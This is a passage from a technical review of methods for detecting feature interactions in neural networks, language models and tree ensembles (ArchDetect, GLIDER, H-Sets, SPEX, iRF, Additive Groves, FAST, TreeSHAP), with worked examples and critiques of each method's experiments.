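For example, suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to the phrase "not very bad" and its masked versions:

| Words on | none | not | very | bad | not, very | not, bad | very, bad | all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

For "not" and "bad", the mixed difference is 0 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 when "very" is on and 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 when it is off, so the pair scores 16. "Very" and "bad" have a mixed difference of −1 whether "not" is on or off, so they score 1. "Not" and "very" score 0.

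Most of the predictions can be reused across many pairs. For instance, when the other features are on, every pair uses the prediction for the full target, and every pair that contains x1 uses the prediction with only x1 off. Scoring all pairs of p features therefore takes p² + p + 2 predictions. For 40 features that is 1,642, compared with 6,240 if all eight predictions were computed separately for each pair.

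ArchDetect then merges pairs that share a feature. In the example, "not, bad" and "very, bad" become one group of three words. Every pair inside a larger interacting group also interacts, so if the method finds all of those pairs, merging puts the whole group together. But merging can also create groups that are too large. The three words here have no three-way interaction, because the mixed difference of "not" and "bad" is 4 whether or not "very" is on. The method also has no cutoff for deciding which pairs really interact. Tsang and colleagues merged the top three pairs in their sentence examples and the top five in their image examples.

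The companion method, ArchAttribute, gives each group the credit described earlier, which is the prediction with only that group on minus the prediction at the baseline. Unlike detection strength, credit includes what each word contributes on its own, so "very bad" has a strength of 1 but a credit of −3. ArchDetect merges pairs that share a word because adding their credits would count that word twice. The credits of "not bad" and "very bad" are 1 and −3, which add up to −2, but the whole phrase changes the score by 0. The merged group has the correct credit of 0.

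### When two contexts are enough

Tsang and colleagues justify skipping the other contexts by assuming that mixing target and baseline values within a group of more than three features does not make the group interact. Their example is a review that reads "bad terrible awful horrible movie". Replacing "awful" with the meaningless token "_" gives "bad terrible _ horrible", which should not trigger anything special in the model.

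A few functions show what happens when the assumption fails. Let the target be all ones and the baseline all zeros:

| Function | Score of x1 and x2 | Pairs found | Groups after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1x2(1 − x3) | 0.5 | all three | {1,2,3} |
| x1x2x3(1 − x4) | 0 | {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} | {1,2,3,4} |
| x1x2(1 − x3)(1 − x4) | 0.5 | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,2}, {3,4} |
| x1x2x3(1 − x4)(1 − x5)(1 − x6) | 0 | none | none |

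In the first function, x1 and x2 interact only when x3 is off. Their mixed difference is therefore 0 in the target context, where x3 is on, and 1 in the baseline context, where x3 is off. The assumption allows this case because the group has only three members.

In the second function, x1 and x2 interact only when x3 is on and x4 is off. Neither context has that combination, so ArchDetect misses the pair. Such a function is plausible, since a three-word idiom that a fourth word negates would behave the same way. Merging happens to repair the error because ArchDetect detects x4's interactions with each of the other three features. Merging doesn't help with the third function, where ArchDetect splits a four-way interaction into two unrelated pairs, or with the fourth, where it finds no interactions.

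ArchDetect can also miss interactions in which the baseline values play no special role. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least three of six warning signs are present and 0 otherwise. A pair of signs can't reach the threshold when the other four are off, and can't change the output when the other four are on. All 15 pairs therefore score 0, even though they all interact. Averaging the scores over all contexts would give 0.625, because the mixed difference is 1 or −1 whenever one or two of the other signs are present. I think this is the more serious weakness, since inputs often contain more evidence than a real classifier needs. A real network would have a smoother threshold, so the scores would be small rather than exactly zero.

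The credits provide a partial check on whether ArchDetect has found every interaction. If it has, the credits of all the groups and remaining single features add up to the difference between the target and baseline predictions. In the warning-sign model, each feature alone has a credit of 0, but the prediction rises by 1, so ArchDetect has missed an interaction. The check also detects a miss in the third function of the table, where the credits add up to 1 but the prediction doesn't change. It doesn't detect the miss in the fourth function, where both numbers are 0. The check is also less informative when the user keeps only the top few pairs, because a gap may come from the pairs left out.

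### The 2020 experiments

Tsang and colleagues first tested ArchDetect on four synthetic functions of 40 features, with a target of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s. ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four, with an AUC of 1.0. The other methods tested included two-way ANOVA, NID and two interaction scores based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. All of these other methods scored at least 0.94 on the first function, which was built from products. On the remaining three functions they scored between 0.48 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

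However, those three functions suit ArchDetect's choice of contexts. They contain rules that output 1 if every feature in a group has a specified value and −1 otherwise. Most of the groups have 20 features, and each rule for these groups requires either all target values or all baseline values. A pair in such a group interacts only when the other 18 features match the rule. If contexts are chosen by coin flips, this happens about once in 262,000 tries, so a method that samples contexts at random will almost never detect the interaction. ArchDetect always checks a context where the other 18 match. If each rule had required ten target values and ten baseline values, ArchDetect would have scored every pair in the group zero too. The experiment confirms that ArchDetect finds the interactions it was designed to find, but not that real models contain mainly those interactions.

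In the second experiment, Tsang and colleagues used two real models, the language model BERT on movie-review sentences and the image classifier ResNet152. They started with the target context, added other contexts to the average one at a time, and measured how much the list of top pairs overlapped with the list before each addition. Adding the baseline context changed the list a lot, so the two contexts provide different information. Adding a third, random context changed it much less, and the overlap soon levelled off. They take this as support for using only two contexts.

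But the overlap would probably rise anyway, because each new context makes up less of the average (a third for the third context, a tenth for the tenth). Many small changes can also add up to a very different list. Comparing the two-context list directly with one from hundreds of contexts would be a stronger test.

### Baselines, patches and tokens

A local interaction is always relative to a baseline. For example, suppose the model is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and both features are 1 in the target input. If the baseline is 0 for each feature, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the baseline is 0.5 for each, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so the interaction disappears even though the model and the target are the same. If a feature's target value equals its baseline value, replacing it with the baseline changes nothing, so no interaction with it can appear.

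No baseline is neutral for every kind of data. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, used the average for numerical features and a vector of zeros for words and categories. For DNA, which has no obvious blank value, they substituted a different nucleotide at random.

The choice of features also affects which interactions can be detected. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, so Archipelago first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and switches each patch on or off as a whole. This hides any interaction within a patch. For example, if a model recognises a dog from its two eyes together, their joint effect looks like an interaction when the eyes lie in separate superpixels, but like the main effect of a single patch when both lie in the same one.

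Text has a similar problem because BERT splits rare words into pieces. In a review that called a movie lousy, unwatchable and unlistenable, Archipelago linked "lousy" with the fragment "un". The link makes sense, but a reader has to work out which word the fragment came from.

Switching features off also creates inputs unlike the training data. In the baseline context, the input is a sentence with two real words and blanks everywhere else. The model's output may reflect how it handles strange inputs rather than how it combines the two words. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues list false interactions from such inputs as an unsolved problem. The target context is safer because it removes at most two features. But when Tsang and colleagues tried ArchDetect without the baseline context, the interactions it found tended to involve less relevant words and image patches. It therefore seems sensible to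 look at the two terms of the score separately and be more cautious about pairs that interact only in the baseline context.

### From single predictions to the whole model

Counting how often a local detector finds the same interaction gives a global ranking. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues did this in a system called GLIDER, which they built for models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. GLIDER doesn't use ArchDetect. For each row of data, it works as follows:

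1. Create 6,000 masked versions of the row by switching random sets of features off, and record the model's prediction for each.
2. Train a small neural network to predict those outputs from the on/off pattern.
3. Read the interactions from the small network's weights with NID.
4. Keep the top interactions, stopping when adding another no longer improves a simple regression model of the outputs.

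GLIDER processes 1,000 rows, which takes 6 million predictions, and then ranks the interactions by the number of rows in which they appeared. On a dataset with 39 features, ArchDetect would need about 1.6 million predictions for the same number of rows, and the interactions would be counted in the same way.

For a model trained on the Avazu advertising data, the most frequent interaction was between a device's internet address and the hour, found in 525 of the 1,000 rows. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues explain that the dataset records time in a single time zone, so the address helps to show the user's local time. Device and app appeared together in 217 rows. If the detector had picked groups at random, even the most frequent interaction would probably have appeared in no more than 71 rows.

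This comparison rules out random picks but not systematic errors. For example, if the model responds oddly to a zero vector for a certain feature, the same false interaction will appear in many rows. Counting can also hide rare interactions, as averaging does. In the earlier example of x1x2x3, where x3 is 1 in one row out of a hundred, the interaction between x1 and x2 would be detected in only about ten of 1,000 rows. But counting lets the user go back and inspect those ten rows.

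GLIDER also passed some tests on new data. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues found candidate word pairs in one set of movie reviews and tested them on sentences from another. "Never" and "fails" interacted in 36 of 40 new sentences, and "not" and "good" in 27 of 40. In a model of how a protein binds to DNA, the six letters of the known binding sequence CACGTG interacted in 97.3% of the 187 places where the sequence occurred.

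They also gave the detected interactions to other advertising models as extra features. On the Criteo dataset, this raised the AUC of the DeepFM model from 0.8079 to 0.8097, which is considered a useful gain in this field. On Avazu, the gains were 0.0003 or less. Better predictions suggest that an interaction exists in the data, but they are only indirect evidence that the original model used it.

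### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, April 2026) detects interactions between individual pixels. It computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, instead of switching pixels off. Each off-diagonal entry is the mixed partial derivative for two pixels at the actual image. As with other derivative methods, this requires replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation.

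The method builds its groups in steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. In a region, choose as a seed the pixel with the highest score from Integrated Gradients, which measures the importance of single features.
3. Compute the mixed derivatives of the seed with all other pixels, and add those above a threshold of 0.5 to the group.
4. If the group has fewer than 2,000 pixels, repeat step 3 from the pixels just added.
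5. Start again in another region until there are five groups.

This avoids blank images at the detection stage, but it can still miss interactions in two ways. First, the derivative describes only how the model behaves very close to the image. In the warning-sign example, the model's output is flat when six signs are present, so all the derivatives are close to zero. Second, the threshold applies to the signed derivative, not its absolute value. If two patches are redundant, so that the second adds less once the first is there, their mixed derivative is negative and the method skips them.

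Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets with Archipelago on four image classifiers and two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs called CUB. Their main measure, ROAD, is how much the model's performance falls when the most highlighted pixels are replaced with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. A higher score means the highlighted pixels had more influence on the model.

| Classifier | ImageNet, Archipelago | ImageNet, H-Sets | CUB, Archipelago | CUB, H-Sets |
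| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| MobileNet | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

H-Sets scored higher in all eight cases. Its maps were at least as concentrated as Archipelago's, but it took 1.2 to 6 times as long per image. Results were mixed on a second measure of faithfulness, the correlation between the importance assigned to random sets of pixels and the change in the prediction when those pixels are replaced. Archipelago did better on DenseNet for both datasets, the two methods tied on VGG for ImageNet, and most of the correlations were near zero.

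None of these measures tests whether the detected pixels interact, because removing an important pixel changes the prediction whether the pixel acts alone or with others. DeepLIFT, which scores pixels one at a time, had a higher ROAD score than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet classifiers (0.43 against 0.34 on VGG and 0.43 against 0.38 on DenseNet).

The paper's own variations also suggest that the Hessian may not be the main reason for the high scores. Raising the interaction threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left ROAD between 0.37 and 0.41 on MobileNet. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as robustness, but it could also mean that the score barely depends on which pairs pass the threshold. The seeds come from a method that ignores interactions, and choosing them at random instead lowered ROAD in all eight cases, for example from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG on CUB. One could measure the Hessian's contribution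 by growing groups of the same size from the same seeds without it and comparing the scores.

### Long texts and language models

ArchDetect needs many predictions for long inputs, and a text of 1,000 words would take about a million. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to tens of thousands, and can find groups of up to about five words as well as pairs.

SPEX treats the model's output as a function of which words are on and expands it in a Fourier transform. Each group of words T has a coefficient F(T). To compute it, take the output for every on/off combination, give it a plus sign if an even number of the words in T are off and a minus sign if the number is odd, and average the results. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the average mixed difference over all contexts. The average *squared* mixed difference, which ArchDetect estimates from two contexts, is

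16 × the sum of F(T)² over all groups T that contain the pair

With the right coefficients, we can compute the average over all contexts without visiting each one. For example, x1x2x3(1 − x4) has 16 coefficients, each of size 1/16. Four of them are for groups that contain both x1 and x2, so the sum gives 16 × 4/256 = 0.25. This is correct because the two features interact in one of the four contexts, but ArchDetect gave the pair a score of 0.

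A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, one for each group of words, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into bins, and the model's outputs give only each bin's total. Most bins contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. An error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, then identifies the group from the pattern. If many coefficients are large, too many of them share bins and the method can fail.

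Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. People had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three marked sentences. This agreement with people is encouraging, although a model could answer correctly using other sentences.

In another example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

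*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of predictions needed by about another factor of ten. The method masks words at random, trains boosted decision trees to predict the language model's outputs from the masks, and computes the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions on two of the paper's tasks.

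ProxySPEX works because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical: a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups with large coefficients. Butler and colleagues listed the groups with the largest coefficients for 20 inputs from each of two tasks. They then removed one word at a time from each group and checked whether the remaining group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the remaining groups were. Decision trees learn such structures easily because they can build up a large interaction one feature at a time. If a large group interacts without its subgroups, as in the product of three features that are each −1 or 1, no first split helps and the trees do worse. Butler and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

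The random masks used by ProxySPEX keep about half of the words. In a text of 256 words, almost every mask keeps between 100 and 156, so the explanation of one prediction comes from inputs that are quite far from the original. Random masks are therefore good at finding interactions like the warning signs, which ArchDetect misses, but poor at finding the 20-feature rules on which ArchDetect did well. The usual accuracy test for these methods has the same limitation, because it measures how well the coefficients predict the model's output on new random masks. Butler and colleagues therefore also started from the full text and removed the words that each method ranked as most influential. Removing the words chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a linear model without interactions.

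Other researchers describe interactions as logical rules. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a language model's output as a sum of AND effects, which apply only if all the words in a group are present, and OR effects. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" have an AND effect that moves the output towards the meaning "beginner". If we use AND effects alone, the effect of a pair is the mixed difference with all other words off, the quantity that ArchDetect squares in its baseline context.

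AND effects are easier to read than Fourier coefficients, but they require more predictions and are more sensitive to noise. The 2026 paper uses all 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt with n units, which is more than a million for 20 words. Kang and colleagues point out that AND effects can amplify small errors in the model's outputs. The AND effect of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each has an independent random error, the total error is about 32 times as large as the error in one output. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which makes the error smaller.

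## Interactions in tree ensembles

A decision tree is easier to read than a neural network. It tests one feature at a time, for example by checking whether x1 is above 3, until a row of data reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Random forests average the predictions of many trees, and boosted ensembles add them up. Some detection methods use the structure of an existing ensemble to find interactions, while others build new trees to find them.

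### Why sharing a path is not enough

Sorokina and colleagues point out that two features, x1 and x2, can interact in a tree only if some path from the root to a leaf splits on both. Otherwise every leaf depends on at most one of them, and the tree is a sum of a function without x1 and a function without x2. An ensemble adds or averages its trees, so two features that never share a path in any tree don't interact in the ensemble either.

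However, features that share a path don't necessarily interact. Take the additive function a·x1 + b·x2, where a is larger than b, both are positive, and the features are independent and equally often −1 and 1. A tree splits on x1 first because x1 has the larger effect. Suppose it then splits on x2 only where x1 = 1, perhaps because the user allows only three leaves. The leaf for x1 = −1 predicts the average of −a − b and −a + b, which is −a:

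| x1 | x2 | True function | Three-leaf tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −a − b | −a |
| −1 | 1 | −a + b | −a |
| 1 | −1 | a − b | a − b |
| 1 | 1 | a + b | a + b |

The expression (1 + x1)/2 equals 1 when x1 = 1 and 0 when x1 = −1, so we can write the tree as

T = a·x1 + b·x2·(1 + x1)/2 = a·x1 + (b/2)·x2 + (b/2)·x1·x2

The last term is a false interaction, which arises because the tree splits on x2 in only one branch. Splitting the remaining leaf on x2 makes the tree additive again, even though every path now includes both x1 and x2.

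A second tree can also remove the false term. Boosting fits each new tree to the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it. Here the residual is 0 where x1 = 1 and b·x2 where x1 = −1, so a second three-leaf tree can fit it exactly with (b/2)·x2 − (b/2)·x1·x2. The two trees add up to a·x1 + b·x2, which has no interaction even though each tree contains one.

### Iterative random forests

Path counts are still attractive for finding large groups, because each path already lists a group of features and nobody has to score every possible combination. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, built a detector on this idea, known as iRF:

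1. Grow a random forest, in which each tree uses a random sample of the rows and each split considers a random subset of the features. Measure each feature's importance by how much its splits improve the separation of the classes. Then grow a new forest that considers important features more often, and repeat.
2. List the features on each row's path in each tree, keeping only the paths that predict the class of interest. Draw five lists at random and keep the features that all five have in common. Do this many times, using a branching scheme called random intersection trees that reuses partial results.
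3. Repeat the search on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the rows drawn with replacement. A group's stability score is the share of samples in which the search returns it.

Intersecting the feature lists from three decision paths, {x1, x2, x7}, {x1, x2, x3, x9} and {x1, x2, x4}, leaves only x1 and x2. If a group of features is on 90% of the paths, the probability that it remains after intersecting five randomly chosen lists is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it is on 30% of them, the probability is 0.2%. Intersection can therefore find common groups without searching through all combinations, and finding a group of six takes about as long as finding a pair.

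The reweighting in step 1 helps iRF recover large groups of interacting features. When important features are near the top of most trees, features that matter only in combination with them are more likely to be useful further down. In the simulations, an ordinary forest rarely recovered groups of more than two features, while iRF recovered groups of up to eight.

Basu and colleagues applied iRF to 7,809 stretches of fruit fly (*Drosophila*) DNA, about 10% of which were active enhancers, sequences that switch on genes in the early embryo. The features measured how strongly various proteins bind to each stretch and how the surrounding DNA packaging is modified. Nine groups of three features had stability scores above 0.5 after five rounds of reweighting, compared with none without reweighting.

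Twenty pairs of transcription factors, proteins that control genes, also scored above 0.5. Earlier studies had linked the two proteins in 16 of these pairs (80%). This is encouraging, but Basu and colleagues counted a pair as known if one protein regulates the other, which doesn't mean that the two proteins' effects on enhancers are non-additive. We would also need the percentage for pairs that iRF did not select as a comparison, since these proteins are some of the best studied in biology.

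The plots of individual groups are stronger evidence. When binding of the protein Krüppel was below its median, fewer than 10% of held-out sequences were active, whatever the levels of two other proteins, Giant and Zelda. Above the median, the share rose as high as 60% where Giant and Zelda were both strongly bound.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF doesn't distinguish additive from non-additive effects. Most of their simulations couldn't reveal this weakness, because all the relevant features belonged to a single rule and any group of them counted as correct. Gao and Sun's comparison was a harder test because it included features with separate main effects, which a detector could mistake for interacting pairs. In that comparison, iRF put 44% of the true pairs in its top 15, about half the share that TreeSHAP did.

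iRF can also miss a weaker interaction when a stronger one is present. In one simulation, some outcomes followed one rule and the rest followed another. When one rule was clearly dominant, iRF failed to recover the other, because the reweighting favours features that are important across the whole dataset.

### When path counts do identify interactions

Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, found conditions under which decision paths contain enough information to separate interactions from main effects. They assume the outcome is a sum of AND rules. Each rule adds a constant when all its features are on the required side of their thresholds, and a rule with one feature is a main effect.

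Depth-weighted prevalence is based on a random walk down a random tree, going left or right with equal probability at each node. It is the probability that the walk meets every feature in a group and takes the specified direction at each one. For a group of k features, this probability can't exceed 1/2ᵏ, because even a walk that meets all of them has only a one-half chance of taking the specified direction at each.

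For example, suppose the outcome is 1 if x1 and x2 are both low and 0 otherwise. Half of the trees split on x1 first and then split on x2 only where x1 is low, since the outcome is already constant elsewhere. The other half do the reverse. Compare this with an outcome that adds a separate effect for each feature, so that every path uses both:

| Group | Upper bound | Prevalence, AND rule | Prevalence, two main effects |
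| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 low, x2 low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 low, x2 high | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x1 low | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The pair "x1 low, x2 low" has the same prevalence in both cases, so we can't tell from prevalence alone whether the features interact. But x1 alone reaches its bound only when it has its own main effect. Behr and colleagues therefore look for groups that reach their bound and contain no smaller group that does. (The paper's formula reverses this inclusion, which seems to be a mistake.) They prove that, with enough data, this procedure finds exactly the true rules. The proof requires independent features and rules that share no features.

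The number of features considered at each split also matters. If it is too small, a path may run out of rows before it splits on a relevant feature. If every split considers all the features, the strongest feature is always at the root and reaches its bound whether or not it has an effect of its own. With many irrelevant features, the theory suggests considering about half of the features at each split, compared with the usual third for regression.

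Larger groups are much harder to find, because detecting a group of k features requires the number of rows and trees to be much greater than 2ᵏ. In simulations with 1,000 rows and 20 features, the procedure almost always recovered a single rule of two to four features, but it almost never succeeded when there were two rules of three or four features each. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, a 2025 paper, extends this theory to interactions that matter only locally.

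### Additive Groves

A more direct approach is to forbid the interaction and see whether predictions get worse. Sorokina and colleagues train one model without restrictions and another that can't model an interaction between x1 and x2. If the restricted model has a clearly larger error on new data, the features interact. The score is the increase in root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

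Preventing an interaction between x1 and x2 without otherwise reducing the model's accuracy is difficult. In a single tree, we could ban x2 from any path that already uses x1. But if x1 is the more important feature, it will often be at the root, and then the tree can't use x2 at all. Its error rises even if the true function is additive. Averaging many such trees doesn't help, because most of them have the same problem.

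Additive Groves prevents x1 and x2 from interacting by using sums of trees in which each tree may use x1 or x2 but not both. One tree can then model the effect of x1 while another models that of x2. Whenever the method trains a tree, it builds one candidate without x1 and another without x2, and keeps the more accurate one. It repeatedly retrains every tree on the residuals of the others, starting with small trees and gradually enlarging them. It then averages many of these sums, each trained on a different bootstrap sample.

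To set a cutoff, Sorokina and colleagues train the unrestricted model ten times and measure how much its error varies. They report an interaction if the restriction raises the error by more than three standard deviations.

They tested the method on the function listed earlier as F1, with 1,000 training rows. After removing two features that had little or no effect, they found six of the eight remaining interacting pairs and no false ones. The two missed pairs were weak because one feature in each varied over only a narrow range. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, they found a six-way interaction among the joint angles, and the other two angles interacted with nothing.

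Testing a group of k features requires k candidate trees at each step instead of two, so testing a single large group is practical. But testing every pair of 100 features would take 4,950 restricted models. The method also depends on the unrestricted model having learned the interaction, because otherwise the restriction makes no difference.

### FAST

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, needed a much faster screen. They were building a model called GA2M, which adds one curve per feature and a surface for each of a limited number of pairs. Explainable boosting machines are a popular version of this model. The screen, called FAST, chooses the pairs:

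1. Fit the curves without any interactions and compute the residuals.
2. For each pair, cut the range of each feature once, which divides the rows into four quadrants.
3. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant, and measure how much this reduces the squared error.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the largest reduction as the pair's score.

If quadrant r contains n(r) rows whose residuals add up to S(r), the reduction is

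S(1)²/n(1) + S(2)²/n(2) + S(3)²/n(3) + S(4)²/n(4)

FAST first groups each feature's values into bins. With eight bins per feature, each pair of features has 49 combinations of cuts. FAST goes through the data once for each pair and stores running totals, so it can then evaluate each combination in only a few operations.

On 10,000 rows from F1, FAST took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the curves, while Additive Groves took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the 11 true pairs at the top but put a false pair above the eleventh. It needs a lot of data when there are many features. In simulations with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, it needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7.

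The score can also pick up main effects that the curves failed to fit. Suppose the mean residuals are 1 in both quadrants where x1 is high and −1 in both where x1 is low. This is purely an effect of x1, but FAST gives the pair a high score. Gao and Sun saw this in one test, where 83% of FAST's false pairs contained a feature with a main effect, and the pair's surface helped to fit the remaining curvature of that effect. In the x1 example, the mixed difference of the four means would be zero, so it is a simple check on FAST's top pairs.

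Lou and colleagues also tried detecting interactions by counting paths. They removed the main effects, fitted trees to the residuals, and looked for features that shared paths more often than expected. The counts did not match the true interactions well, and computing them took considerably longer than running FAST.

Adding terms for pairs of features to the curves-only model reduced its error by an average of 16% on five regression datasets and 19% on five classification datasets. Random forests reduced error by 17% and 21%, respectively, relative to the same curves-only model. The pair terms therefore accounted for most of the forests' advantage, although this doesn't prove that each pair interacts.

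These averages are weak evidence of how well FAST chooses pairs, because Lou and colleagues added every pair on the five datasets with the fewest features and used FAST's top 1,000 only on the other five. On the dataset with the most features, about 5,000, adding FAST's pairs cut the error rate from 3.95% to 2.91%, while adding the same number of random pairs cut it to 3.53%.

FAST and Additive Groves both train their own models, so they detect interactions in the data. One could use them to study an existing ensemble by training them to predict its outputs instead of the real outcomes.

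### Shapley interaction values

Shapley interaction values measure interactions in the existing ensemble. For one row of data, let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the row's values and the others vary as in the data. For each set S of features other than x1 and x2, compute

v(S with x1 and x2) − v(S with x1) − v(S with x2) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction value of features x1 and x2 is a weighted average of mixed differences, one for each set S of the other features. In each difference, the other features outside S are averaged out. Every size of set gets the same total weight, divided equally among the sets of that size. Some programs report half of the interaction value for x1 with x2 and half for x2 with x1. To rank pairs, we average the absolute values over the rows of the data.

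With 100 features, there are 2⁹⁸ sets S of other features to consider for each pair. TreeSHAP, developed by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, avoids listing them by using the tree's structure. It follows the branch that matches the row at splits on features in S, and follows both branches at other splits, weighting them by their share of the training rows. Only the features on a path can affect that path's contribution, so the calculation is exact and fast.

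In the three-leaf tree, the Shapley interaction value for x1 and x2 is (b/2)·x1·x2, so the pair scores b/2. This is correct because that tree contains an interaction. In the second boosted tree, the value is −(b/2)·x1·x2. Shapley values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees, so the total is zero. TreeSHAP therefore gives the right answer for the ensemble, whereas path counts would report the pair in both trees.

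Taking the absolute value in each row also prevents some of the cancellation that affects the H-statistic. In the earlier example, x1·x2·x3, the difference for x1 and x2 is 0 when S is empty and x1·x2·x3 when S contains x3. The Shapley interaction value is half of x1·x2·x3, so every row contributes ½ to the score.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (August 2026) compared TreeSHAP with methods that work for any model. TreeSHAP, which computes exact values, was 10 to 100 times faster on tree ensembles. The paper proposes its own method for explaining selected predictions in detail, but recommends TreeSHAP-IQ, which extends TreeSHAP to larger groups of features, for measuring interaction strength in trees. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) instead splits an ensemble into main effects and interactions using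 the Hoeffding decomposition, also called the functional ANOVA.

Shapley values rank interactions but don't provide a cutoff. Choosing a cutoff requires a formal test, such as the one in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which also covers trees.

### Exclusive-or

All detectors that rely on ordinary trees have trouble finding interactions between features that have no main effects. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the outcome depends on whether two yes/no features differ. If we write the features as −1 and 1, exclusive-or is the product x1·x2.

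Trees are usually grown greedily, by choosing at each step the split that most reduces the variance of the outcome. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally often −1 and 1, and the outcome is their product. The outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and both remain the same in each half after a split on x1. A further split on x2 would reduce the variance to 0, but the greedy criterion gives no basis for making the first split.

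The tree's first split is then random. With 100 features, about ten trees in a forest of 500 would split first on x1 or x2. The others might split on one of them later. A path of ten random splits on different features has about a 19% chance of including x1 or x2, but ten splits reduce a sample of 1,000 rows to about one row per node. The forest therefore learns the interaction only weakly, if at all.

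This affects the detectors differently:

- iRF has few paths to count, and its reweighting has little to amplify. Basu and colleagues expect it to do worse when no feature in the interaction has a main effect and there are many more features than rows.
- Additive Groves finds no loss of accuracy if its unrestricted trees never learned the interaction.
- TreeSHAP correctly measures what the forest learned, which may be almost nothing.
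- FAST succeeds because it cuts both features together. The curves are flat, so the residual is x1·x2, and its mean in the four quadrants is 1, −1, −1 and 1. Predicting these means removes all of the error.

FAST has the same problem with three-way interactions. For x1·x2·x3, the mean residual is zero in every quadrant of every pair of features, so every pair scores zero.

Lou and colleagues noticed that fitting pairs after main effects always creates a problem like exclusive-or. Once the single-feature curves fit as well as possible, no cut on a single feature can reduce the error further, so a greedy tree would choose its first split at random. They therefore build the surface for each pair from small trees. For each tree, they try every cut on one feature, find the best cut on the other feature in each half, and keep the best combination.

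Exact balance is rare in real data. If x1 is 1 in three-quarters of the rows, the product averages 0.5 when x2 = 1 and −0.5 when x2 = −1, so the tree has a useful first split. Such imbalance explains how iRF succeeded when Basu and colleagues tested it on exclusive-or rules. In the four-feature version, they set the threshold so that each feature was "on" in only a quarter of the rows, partly to give the features detectable main effects. Switching one feature on then raised the probability of a positive outcome from 44% to 56%, before they added noise.

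### Whether forests separate interactions from main effects

A random forest's importance scores may not show an interaction that the forest has learned. In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) distinguish capturing an interaction (using the interacting features) from detecting it (identifying the effect as an interaction).

One study simulated 1,000 people with 100 SNPs, positions in the DNA where people commonly differ. Two SNPs formed the pair of interest, five had only main effects and 93 had no effect. The pair followed one of five patterns, including "interaction only" and "no interaction". Across 800 scenarios with 100 repetitions each, the study tested how highly various importance scores ranked the two SNPs, individually or as a pair.

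Forests usually captured the interaction. With moderate effects, both interacting SNPs ranked in the top seven on the importance score based on split quality in almost every repetition. But this doesn't show that forests can handle exclusive-or, because the "interaction only" SNPs had main effects in the sense used here. In one published setting, the disease risk averaged over the other SNP is 35%, 42% or 50% for people with zero, one or two copies of the rarer variant, respectively.

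Wright and colleagues tested three scores for detecting interacting pairs of features, and all three performed poorly. The first is the loss of accuracy when both features are shuffled, the second is how close together the features split in the trees, and the third compares the joint loss of accuracy with the sum of the separate losses. In the setting with moderate effects, all three scores ranked the tested pair highly more often when it did *not* interact than when it had only an interaction. The ranking left out every pair with an irrelevant SNP, so there were only 21 pairs to choose from.

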